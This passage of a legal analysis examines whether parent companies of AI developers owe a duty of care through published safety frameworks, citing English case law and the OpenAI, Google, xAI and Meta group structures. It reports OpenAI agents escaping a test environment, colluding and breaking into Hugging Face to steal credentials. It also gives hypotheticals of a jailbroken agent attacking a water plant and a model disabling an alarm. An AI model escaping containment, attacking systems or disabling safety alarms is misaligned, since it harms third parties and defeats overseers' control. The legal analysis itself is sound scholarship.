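Some developers now have to publish a safety framework by law, so Holdings may say that it did not volunteer for anything.

The leading case on this point is *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006). In January 2001, the tax authorities obtained orders freezing the accounts of two companies that owed large sums of VAT, and faxed the orders to Barclays. Within hours of receiving each order, the bank let substantial payments leave the accounts (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2006). The authorities later won judgment against the companies but could not collect the money, so they sued the bank for negligence.

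The Court of Appeal thought Barclays owed the tax authorities a duty of care, but the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. Barclays was bound by a court order and had not volunteered to protect the authorities' money. Courts could already enforce such an order by punishing a bank for contempt if it knowingly helped someone breach it, and the judges did not add a claim for damages.

Holdings would argue that a statute requiring it to publish a framework is like the freezing order. But Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in the same case also helps the residents. He said that a duty of care normally arises from something the defendant has decided to do, and that "it does not much matter why he decided to do it". A court cannot derive a duty of care directly from a statutory duty, but it can derive one from what a defendant does while carrying out that duty, just as if the defendant had acted voluntarily.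 Lord Reed adopted this reasoning in *Poole* and gave the example of the psychologist in *Phelps*, who was doing the job her employer paid her to do.

The question is therefore what Holdings decided for itself, which depends on what each law requires.

#### Which laws are in force

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developers it covers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators and what internal governance it uses to ensure that it follows its own procedures. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

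New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish, but not until 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Act does not itself require a public framework. Developers can choose to sign the EU's code of practice, which commits them to write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

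In December 2026, California is the only one of the three that directly compels a developer to publish a framework. If Holdings published its framework in 2024, or falls outside the Californian law, it cannot claim that any of these laws forced it to publish.

#### Compelled to publish but free to choose the words

If Senate Bill 53 does apply to Holdings, the company's best argument is that it had no more choice than Barclays. The legislature wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, and it set its own penalty for breaking the rules. If every required disclosure were also a promise to the world, a company could not obey the law without exposing itself to claims from anyone its models might injure. Holdings could add that if the legislature had meant injured people to have a right to sue under the Act, it would have given them one.

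English judges distinguish regulatory duties from duties of care. Mr Gibson lost almost £1.5 million over ten years on Betfair's betting exchange and sued to recover much of it. CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair* reports that the court followed *Calvert* and held that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care, whatever regulators may require of them. Clifford Chance (2025) told the industry that complying with its licences was still paramount, but that the judgment had made it harder for customers to recover losses in the civil courts.

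The residents reply that the Californian law specifies which subjects a developer must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. The developer must describe its internal governance, but the law does not require a parent to have its own team review every test before release. If Holdings claimed that its team did this, it made the claim by choice, because it could have complied by truthfully stating that Lab runs and reviews its own tests.

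Ordinary company reports raise the same problem, because the Companies Act prescribes some of their contents. In its intervention in *Vedanta*, the International Commission of Jurists argued that statements in these reports must still be relevant to whether a company has assumed responsibility for a subsidiary's effect on the environment. The Act required Vedanta to report on the environment, but it did not require the case study in Vedanta's 2017–18 annual report, which described how the water discharged from Konkola's mines had become cleaner since Vedanta took over.

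Lord Briggs then relied on Vedanta's publications without separating what the law required from what the company had volunteered. He was treating them as evidence of what Vedanta did, and a statement can be good evidence of that even if the law compelled it. He did not address whether a compelled statement can also be an undertaking.

The residents seem to have the better argument on the facts that matter most to them. A court could ask, of each sentence they rely on, whether Holdings could have complied with the law without writing it. A bare statement that Holdings has a framework would not help the residents, since the law required one. The claim that its safety team reviews every result would help them, because Holdings could have left it out and still complied. Sentences such as "our board oversees compliance" fall in between, because the law required a description of governance and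 Holdings gave a brief and possibly accurate one. A judge would be reluctant to treat that as a promise to the public.

Once Holdings has published the claim about its safety team, its duty under Californian law to comply with its published framework may oblige it to carry out the reviews. Holdings could then argue that it did not volunteer to do the reviews, because the law requires them. This argument is not very convincing, since the obligation exists only because of what Holdings chose to write.

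Freshfields observed after *Vedanta* that reporting laws and investors push companies to say more, while the risk of litigation gives them reasons to say less. AI developers face much the same pressures, but the documents they have to publish are about how their products might cause a catastrophe.

### Misleading customers and investors

A false claim to supervise may also break other laws, which are easy to confuse with a duty of care. Suppose Holdings publishes its sentence about the safety team, but the team does not exist. A consumer pays for Lab's chatbot because of the claim, an investor buys shares in Holdings, and the residents drink the water.

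UK consumer law forbids businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect decisions such as whether to buy something. The consumer's complaint is about a bad purchase, whether or not anybody was hurt.

The investor would sue under section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which can require a company with publicly traded shares to compensate investors for money they lost on those shares because of misleading statements in the information it publishes to the market. The investor must have relied on the statement, and a senior manager must have known that it was untrue or been reckless about whether it was, so carelessness is not enough.

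The residents have not bought anything from Lab or invested in Holdings, so neither law gives them a claim for their illness. A duty of care would also reach further in one respect. Suppose the safety team did exist and reviewed every model for two years before Holdings quietly reassigned its members. The sentence was true when Holdings published it, so an investor who bought shares that week was not misled. The residents could still say that Holdings had undertaken to review Lab's models and then stopped, which fits the word "abdication" better than never having started.

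## Which company in an AI group makes the promise

In the worked example, everyone knows that Holdings wrote the framework and Lab built the model. Real developers publish under names like "Google" and "OpenAI", which most people use for a whole group of companies, and a brand name can't owe anyone a duty of care. Anyone suing the parent of a real AI developer would first have to work out which company made the promise.

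California's Senate Bill 53 places its duties on the "large frontier developer" itself (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Affiliates' revenue counts towards whether a developer is large enough, but a parent that trains no models does not have to publish anything. Most frameworks will therefore probably come from the company that trains the models.

A parent can still publish a framework for its subsidiary, as Holdings did. If the subsidiary publishes its own framework and the parent stays silent, a court can learn very little about the parent from the framework alone. If a single company publishes the framework and develops the models, an injured person can sue that company for its own carelessness without relying on a parent's duty of care.

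### The argument against a parent that publishes

Someone suing a parent over its framework would have to establish something like this:

1. The parent issued the framework.
2. The framework governs how the subsidiary tests and releases its models.
3. The parent enforces the framework, or says publicly that it does.
4. The parent could foresee that careless testing might injure people like the claimant.

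The claimant would conclude that the parent owed them a duty of care.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of almost any group-wide policy, and without premise 3 they support only a claim that the policy was faulty. Premise 4 is usually the easiest to prove, because developers write their safety frameworks about the harm their models might do. Even if all four are true, the parent can answer that it never took responsibility for the claimant's safety, so the argument is more useful for getting a claim to trial than for winning it.

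It also makes authorship look more important than it is. Lord Briggs asked how far a parent had intervened in its subsidiary's operations, and a parent can intervene by enforcing rules that the subsidiary wrote. A claimant who can't prove premise 1 might still win with strong evidence on premise 3. A claimant in a case about OpenAI would be in roughly that position.

### Google, Google DeepMind and Alphabet

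Google DeepMind's twenty-page *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not mention Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google, or identify any other legal entity. It uses "we" and "Google" throughout.

Google DeepMind publishes the framework on its own website and says "we built" it. Google (2026) also lists it among Google's own frameworks in an update on responsible AI. These descriptions are consistent if Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Fortune (2025) called Google DeepMind the Google division responsible for the Gemini models. Brookings includes "Google DeepMind" in a list of companies that the Californian law covers, which is reasonable shorthand, but nobody can sue a division separately from its company.

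The obvious defendant is Google LLC, the American company listed in Google's terms of service as the provider for users in Britain. On that view, Google LLC both publishes the framework and develops the models, while its parent, Alphabet, makes no statement in the framework. The residents could sue Google LLC for its own conduct, but they would need evidence from outside the framework to hold Alphabet liable.

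The framework is vague about who approves a release. Once a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, Google will release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same unnamed function can allow a small release to trusted testers without a full assessment. When Google revises the framework, "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. In a short section on governance, Google says it has allocated responsibility "across all levels of the organization". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, called this section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

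A court would be reluctant to find that Alphabet had publicly undertaken to supervise Google in a document that doesn't mention Alphabet. The phrase "all levels of the organization" could include Alphabet's board, but nothing in the text requires that reading.

The framework is also unclear about other companies in the group. Its glossary defines an external deployment as a release to entities "outside of Google" and an internal one as a release restricted to Google employees. Alphabet also owns Waymo, a self-driving car company that is not part of Google. If "Google" means Google LLC and its subsidiaries, giving Waymo a new model would be an external deployment and would need the corresponding approvals. If "Google" loosely means everything Alphabet owns, the release might not count as external. Google may have settled this internally, but a claimant would have to ask which meaning it uses.

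#### The London company

Google might be a publishing parent. It bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and combined it with its own AI researchers in 2023. If the London company still employs the people who test a Gemini model, and Google LLC issues the framework they must follow, then Google LLC is in roughly the position of Holdings and the London company is in that of Lab.

Premises 1 and 2 would be fairly easy to prove on those facts. For premise 3, the residents could point to Google's public commitment that its governance function reviews the risk before a release. If the reviewers work for Google LLC, then Google LLC's staff are deciding whether the London company's model is safe, which would also help the residents on route 1. If they work for the London company, Google LLC could say that it wrote a policy and left its subsidiary to apply it.

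Google DeepMind applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro and published a report on the results. Its researchers looked for plausible ways the model could help someone cause severe harm with biological or other weapons, and described their estimates of that harm as highly uncertain. The report would help prove that Google had thought about injury to the public, but it concerns people misusing the model, which is not what happened at the water plant.

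*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the previous version on Google DeepMind's blog. Their names are public, but readers can't tell from the framework which company the three were writing for.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit parent

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. In May 2026 the company added a second document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, though OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation.

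Unlike Google's framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility to particular companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. In the EU, OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the most powerful models and is responsible for complying with the code of practice. On those two statements alone, OpenAI would be another group in which the subsidiaries make the promise and the parent does not.

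The parent, however, has made public commitments of its own. This is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit formerly called OpenAI, Inc. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a restructuring in October 2025 left the Foundation with 26% of the shares in the main business, OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. But special voting rights let the Foundation appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time. Unlike BHP, which needed Vale's agreement to control Samarco, the Foundation can choose the directors alone.

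OpenAI also says publicly that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee provides governance over the safety practices of "all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group". This is close to the kind of statement Lord Briggs had in mind for route 4, although "governance" is vaguer than "supervision".

#### The agreement with California

The nonprofit signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) in October 2025 so that the state would not object to the restructuring. Under the agreement, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to OpenAI Group. It oversees safety across the nonprofit and its controlled affiliates "with respect to model development and deployment". A separate contract gives it "an effective approval right" over what OpenAI Group does about safety and security. The committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the model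 is within the applicable risk thresholds.

This resembles the version of the worked example in which a Holdings committee must approve every release. OpenAI's committee also seems to use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also often asked for more data "prior to final review", which had caused delays too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quoted this testimony in its review of how OpenAI had kept its commitments.

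"Final review" suggests a regular step before release. If so, the Foundation is involved in the decision that would release a dangerous model, and a court might find that it was helping to manage releases (route 1). The older *Preparedness Framework* suggests otherwise, because it lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject safety recommendations and describes the committee's role as overseeing those decisions.

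That document also refers to "our Board's Safety and Security Committee" without specifying whose board it is. OpenAI published the document before the restructuring, when the question mattered less. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, so OpenAI has had an opportunity to clarify this.

#### Whom the Foundation was protecting

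Holdings could argue that its audits were only meant to protect its investment, but the Foundation would have trouble making that argument. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group's directors and safety committee members may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

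A claimant who says that the Foundation has therefore undertaken to protect the public still needs something that connects its supervision of OpenAI Group with their own safety. The Foundation's charitable purpose explains why it supervises the company, but that purpose extends to "all of humanity", the largest possible class of people. The police in *Tindall* also had a duty to the public, but they owed Mr Tindall no duty of care.

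The agreement might help to provide that connection, because the attorney general signed it on behalf of the people of California and relied on it as a specific assurance when deciding not to object. Someone injured in California could argue that the state had asked for safety oversight on their behalf, somewhat as the water company might ask Holdings about a particular model. English residents would be in a weaker position. The Foundation would also point to paragraph 23, which limits the terms to the parties and does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation.

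#### Who "OpenAI" is

In the California agreement, "OpenAI" means the nonprofit Foundation together with its subsidiaries. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the name on nearly every page but doesn't define it. A claimant could argue that the Foundation is one of the companies promising in the framework not to deploy a model whose risks are too high.

This argument is clever but probably not strong, because the same framework assigns legal compliance to two named subsidiaries and gives the Foundation's committee the role of receiving material updates "for oversight". The better case against the Foundation relies on the committee's powers and how it has used them, and depends little on who published the framework.

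The Foundation also could not easily repeat the defence that worked in *Thompson*, where the director the parent had appointed was acting for the subsidiary. After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to find a second director who would not sit on that board. But the safety committee is part of the nonprofit, so its members are presumably acting for the nonprofit when they vote on committee matters, whichever other boards they sit on. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described the committee's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI.

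A claimant might win against the Foundation and still recover little, because much of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI Group shares. Claimants would most want another defendant if an accident bankrupted OpenAI Group, but those shares could then be worth very little.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

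The break-in appears to have been unintended, like the accident at the water plant, but it damaged a company's systems rather than anyone's health. Hugging Face would have an obvious claim against the company that ran the test. If it also wanted to sue the Foundation, the published frameworks might not help much. The models were still in testing, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models that OpenAI has released externally and only partly covers internal use.

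The California agreement is broader, because the committee's oversight covers development as well as deployment. What the committee knew would matter most. If OpenAI's managers told it in June that agents were misbehaving and it let the tests continue, the Foundation had a real chance to intervene in the activity that caused the damage. If nobody told the committee, Hugging Face would have to argue that the Foundation should have arranged to hear about such problems. That would be a complaint about failing to supervise, which would depend on the Foundation having undertaken to supervise.

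### SpaceX and xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, published its own risk management framework in August 2025. SpaceX bought it six months later. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the rocket company's share of the combined value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. Just before the deal, the AI business and the social network X both belonged to a company called xAI Holdings, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

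SpaceX did not issue the August 2025 framework, and buying a subsidiary's shares doesn't make a parent the author of the subsidiary's promises. If xAI remained a separate company and kept its own framework, SpaceX would be a silent parent, and premise 2 would hold only in the sense that the framework governs the company that wrote it.

That could change without anyone rewriting the framework. SpaceX might republish the document under its own name, or its safety staff might start approving Grok releases. It might also absorb the AI business completely. SpaceX would then both publish the framework and develop the models, and an injured person could sue it directly. A claimant should look at how the group was structured on the day of the release that caused the injury, because an organisation chart from the week of the purchase could be out of date.

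The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the liability of directors and officers, warned that the purchase brought xAI's litigation and regulatory risks into SpaceX's operations. It dealt mainly with whether the directors had served their shareholders properly, a question that would not help the residents.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's case is much simpler. Meta Platforms, Inc., the listed company at the top of the group, itself licenses the Llama models to users in Britain. If one of those models injures somebody here, the claimant can sue the top company for its own part in the release. Meta's published framework would be evidence of what a careful developer in its position thought necessary, and the court would not have to decide whether a parent had assumed responsibility for a subsidiary's work.

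Even here the position depends on where the user is, because the Llama licences name Meta Platforms Ireland Limited for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A French claimant who starts from the licence could therefore need a parent-company argument to sue the American parent, Meta Platforms, Inc., as well, when a London claimant relying on the same framework and model would not. But if Meta Platforms, Inc. trained the model, the French claimant could also sue it as the developer, regardless of the licence.

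Microsoft publishes a framework for its own models, and METR included that framework in its comparison. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest outside shareholder. Its framework doesn't make it responsible for OpenAI's models, just as Holdings' framework would not make Holdings responsible for a competitor in which it owned a few shares. To hold Microsoft liable for something OpenAI released, a claimant must show that Microsoft was involved in that release.

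### What the public record supports

The table applies the four premises to each company that a claimant might treat as the parent. Google LLC has its own row because it could be the parent of the London company.

| Possible defendant | 1. Issued the framework | 2. Framework governs the subsidiary | 3. Enforces it or says so | 4. Could foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | No; Google published it | Yes, though Alphabet's part in this is unknown | No support in the framework | Probably |
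| Google LLC, if the London company develops the model | Probably | Probably | Partly; an unnamed body reviews releases | Yes, at least for misuse |
| OpenAI Foundation | Doubtful; two subsidiaries are responsible for compliance | Yes | Yes; its committee has an approval right and has delayed models | Yes |
| SpaceX | No, at least for the 2025 version | Yes, if xAI still uses it | Depends on what SpaceX has done since the purchase | Probably |
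| Meta Platforms, Inc. | Yes | Not needed; it develops models itself | Not needed | Yes |

None of these groups clearly matches the arrangement in which Holdings writes a framework for Lab. OpenAI's Foundation comes closest to being a parent that a court might hold responsible, but it is doubtful whether the Foundation published the framework.

Most of the defendants could probably have foreseen the harm, but foreseeability needs some care because the *Frontier Governance Framework* is concerned with severe harm, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. An accident that made 200 people ill and killed nobody would fall well below that. OpenAI could fairly argue that it never promised to prevent such accidents by following this framework. It would find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable, since the framework also covers models that people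 can no longer reliably direct or shut down, and a company that foresees a catastrophe can usually foresee a smaller accident of the same kind.

### What only disclosure would show

A claimant against the Foundation would first ask for the contract that gives its safety committee the approval right. OpenAI had to give a copy to California's attorney general, but according to Not For Private Gain, it has not published the relevant terms or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the contract requires the committee's consent to every major release, the Foundation takes part in each one. If the committee can only object when it sees a problem, the Foundation will say that OpenAI Group makes its own decisions.

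The committee's powers also come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The resolution is unpublished too, as are the reasons for the two delays Kolter described. The minutes might show that the committee read test results closely and demanded more, or that busy directors accepted what the company's managers told them.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. OpenAI's lawyers could use this to argue that such a small body cannot have been managing anything. As with Vedanta's 19 employees, a claimant could reply that OpenAI should not then have told the public that the committee governed safety across the group.

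For Google, the claimant would want to know who sits in the "appropriate governance function" and which company pays them. Agreements between Google LLC and the London company might show which company owns the models and which is responsible for testing them. Alphabet would become part of the case only if the documents showed that its own people were involved, for example if its directors had discussed whether a particular Gemini model was safe enough to release. An email like the one in which a BHP executive listed what BHP "required" of Samarco's new chief executive would help the claimant more than anything in the published framework.

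### Lawsuits against parents and investors

Claimants in the United States have already sued large companies over AI systems that other companies developed. Part of *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen, covers litigation against AI start-ups and their "Big Tech backers". The main example since that article involves Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters.

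Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Alphabet in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after spending months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. Google was not Character.AI's parent company. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before they left to start Character.AI, and in August 2024 Google paid to license the company's technology and hired them back.

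Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to Character.AI and knew the technology was dangerous because its own researchers had warned about it. Google said the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the claims against Google to continue. At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, much as an English judge would. If they were, Google could be liable as the manufacturer of a component in a defective product and for knowingly helping Character.AI to do wrong. Both theories relied on what Google had supplied and what it knew, not on Google having issued a safety policy for Character.AI or claimed to supervise it.

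Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. There was no trial, so no court found that Google had contributed to the boy's death. The ruling is useful mainly as an example of how a claimant can pursue a technology company that holds no controlling stake in the developer.

A case against OpenAI is closer to the argument about published policies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the nonprofit as well as the operating companies and Sam Altman. They alleged that the nonprofit governed the whole organisation and was responsible for publishing its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. This allegation is essentially premise 1, although the Model Spec covers models' everyday conduct and is not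 a frontier safety framework. OpenAI denied liability and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions. The estate alleged that Microsoft had approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. This claim did not depend on the size of Microsoft's shareholding. An English lawyer would put it under route 1. To prove it, the estate would need records of who at Microsoft saw the test results and what they agreed to.

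## From duty to liability when an AI system causes harm

Suppose the residents obtain the records they need, and a judge accepts that Holdings owed them a duty of care. They still have to prove that the duty covers the kind of loss they suffered, that Holdings was careless, and that they would have stayed well if it had been careful. If a criminal attacked the water plant, they also have to explain why Holdings should pay for someone else's crime.

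### Which losses a claimant can recover

In July 1988 a delivery driver tipped 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a water treatment works near Camelford in Cornwall, and the chemical reached people's taps. Illness is the easy case for liability, and the water company accepted that it had to compensate the customers it had made ill. In *AB v South West Water Services* (1993) those customers sought further damages for how the company had behaved, and the Court of Appeal refused. Damages for negligence cover an injury and its consequences, such as lost wages, but not anger at the company. They also cover damaged property, so a household whose boiler corroded could claim for the boiler.

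Residents who drank the water but feel well have a weaker claim, even if they are worried. In *Johnston v NEI International Combustion* (2007), the House of Lords dismissed claims by men who had breathed asbestos dust and had harmless scars on the lining of their lungs. The men had a higher risk of serious disease and were understandably frightened, but the court held that neither the scars nor the risk nor the fear counted as damage.

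The rules for psychiatric harm are stricter. The claimant needs a recognised illness, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, rather than distress alone. Someone whom the defendant put in physical danger can usually claim for such an illness. Someone who became ill from seeing another person hurt must have had a close relationship with the victim and, since *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), must have witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath. The claimants in *Paul* included two daughters who saw their father die of a heart attack, which they said his hospital should have prevented. They lost because a death from untreated disease is not an accident. A mother who watches her child fall ill at home from poisoned water would probably lose too, because she did not see anything go wrong at the water plant, though she could argue that the poisoning was itself the accident.

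The starting point is that nobody can recover purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks' owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for other batches it had no power to melt, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. The same rule applies to the profit a café loses when it closes for a week because the tap water is unsafe. The main exception is where the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant, which for financial loss usually requires the claimant to have relied on the defendant.

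AI systems can do a lot of damage that negligence law does not easily cover. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a "remedial black-hole problem" in American law. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child who then suffers severe distress, ordinary negligence law gives the victim no claim against the developer. English law has much the same gap. The customer could not easily sue for deceit instead, because deceit requires a human who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement.

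| Harm | Kind of loss | Likely position in English negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents fall ill from the water | Bodily injury | Recoverable |
| The water corrodes boilers | Property damage | Recoverable |
| Residents feel well but fear future illness | Anxiety | Not recoverable |
| A mother develops a psychiatric illness after seeing her child ill at home | Psychiatric, through harm to someone else | Probably not recoverable |
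| A chatbot worsens a user's psychosis without physical injury | Psychiatric, suffered directly | Unsettled |
| A café closes while the water is unsafe | Purely financial | Not recoverable |
| An AI sales agent cheats a customer | Purely financial | Recoverable only if the defendant assumed responsibility |
| An agent copies a company's private code | Mostly financial | Doubtful, since the original code is undamaged |

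Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. This would be a considerable change, and no English court has made it. For now, a duty of care that covers the residents' illness would not necessarily cover the café next door.

### When someone else commits the crime

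English law does not usually hold one person liable for failing to stop another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the retailer Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema in Scotland and left it empty. Young people broke in and lit a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that Littlewoods, which had not known that anyone was lighting fires there, was not liable. If it had been, the owner of any empty building might have to guard it around the clock to protect neighbours.

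Besides the exceptions for assumed responsibility and control, Lord Goff recognised one for a defendant that carelessly creates a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off. He gave the example of someone who stores many fireworks in an unlocked shed, where mischievous children find them.

The leading case on control is *Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped and damaged a yacht. The Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty because its officers had custody of the boys. Lord Diplock limited that duty to people whose property the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping.

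The UK Supreme Court said in *Tindall* (2024) that a defendant generally has no duty to protect others from a danger it did not create, whether that danger is black ice or another person's crime.

In a different version of the example, a criminal tells an agent built on Lab's model that it is carrying out an authorised security test. The agent finds a weakness in the water plant's controls, breaks in and raises the chemical dose. The residents suffer the same illness as before.

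Their claim against Lab is now much harder, and their claim against Holdings harder still. Lavy and colleagues, who drafted the Taskforce's statement, thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm its misuse could cause. But they expected such cases to be rare, and even rarer for more general-purpose models. They compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will use the knives to stab people.

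A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could be so much more serious and widespread. It points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a company involved in selling an old ship owed a duty to a worker who died breaking it up in Bangladesh. The company knew where that one ship would probably go and how dangerous the yards there were, whereas an AI lab knows only that some of its many users will be criminals.

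Unlike a knife manufacturer, a developer may also be able to intervene after the sale. If the criminal used the model through Lab's own servers, Lab could have monitored the requests and closed the account. If Lab saw the attack developing for three days and did nothing, the residents could compare it to the officers in *Dorset Yacht*, though Lab never had the criminal in custody. If Lab had published the model's weights for anyone to download, it could have done neither, and the residents might be unable to prove which model the criminal had used.

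Holdings has no contact with Lab's users, so the residents would need to show that it had taken over the job of stopping misuse. Suppose Lab had a team watching for attacks, and Holdings told it to disband the team because a central one would take over, but nobody ever set up the central team. *Tindall* helps the residents because the court accepted that deterring someone else from protecting a person can count as making matters worse. The justices disapproved an older ruling that the coastguard was not liable for sending a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong place during a search for missing canoeists. The coastguard and the Navy were separate legal persons, as Holdings and Lab are, so misdirecting the Navy was like misdirecting any outside rescuer.

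Even then, Holdings would say that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. That argument usually fails when the defendant's duty was to guard against that very crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for what the thief took. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that developers should be able to blame the user for a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) only if it was sophisticated. Otherwise, a company could install weak safeguards and then use their failure as a defence.

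Safety frameworks mostly cover criminal misuse, so a company that publishes one can hardly say that it did not foresee such crimes. But foreseeing a crime does not create a duty to prevent it. The residents' claim is strongest when the harm is accidental, and the framework may barely discuss accidents.

### Using the framework to prove carelessness

Assuming the duty covers the accident, the residents would naturally start with Holdings' own framework to prove that the company was careless.

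By statute, a driver who breaks the Highway Code is not automatically liable for the crash that follows, but either side can use the breach as evidence. Judges would probably treat an AI company's framework similarly, but with more caution, because the company wrote the rules for itself and may have aimed higher than the law requires. If the framework calls for four weeks of testing and Holdings stopped after three, the residents can show that it broke its own rule, but they still need an expert to say that three weeks was too short.

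The reason a framework gives for a rule can matter more than the rule itself. If the framework explains that shorter tests miss faults in long-running agents, Holdings knew the risk when it stopped testing early. In *Stokes v GKN* (1968), about a worker who died of cancer caused by factory oil, the judge said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. Detailed research in a framework is good evidence of such knowledge.

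American courts seem more willing to infer negligence from a broken standard. Lawfare reports that they generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have some legal force.

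Following the framework does not rule out negligence either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. In English law too, a company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. Suppose Holdings ran every test in its framework, and then an engineer emailed to say that the model had switched off an alarm during an internal trial. A reasonable company would investigate, whether or not its framework required it.

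Ramakrishnan doubts some scholars' fear that courts will struggle with a model's inner workings, because a judge can assess a company's policies and release decisions without tracing how billions of numbers produced one bad action, much as judges deal with human error without studying the brain. Ramakrishnan also suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, a jury should be free to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. English law has a similar principle for accidents that do not normally happen without negligence. Such an inference would help the residents much more against Lab than against Holdings, since an agent's switching off an alarm is evidence that somebody built or tested it badly, but not that the parent did.

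### A 48% chance of avoiding the harm

Suppose Holdings carelessly skipped a proper test. The experts agree that the test had a 60% chance of catching the fault. If it had, there was an 80% chance that Holdings would have stopped the release. The residents would have stayed well only if both things had happened:

0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

The civil standard of proof is more than 50%, so the residents lose on this calculation. But they win if the judge takes the steps one at a time, because the test would probably have caught the fault and Holdings would probably then have stopped the release, so each finding meets the standard.

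English courts normally work in the second way. In *Re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that when the law requires proof of a fact, the judge must decide whether it happened, and the only possible values are 0 and 1. A judge who finds that the test would probably have caught the fault therefore treats that as certain when deciding the next question, and disregards the 40% chance that the test would have missed it.

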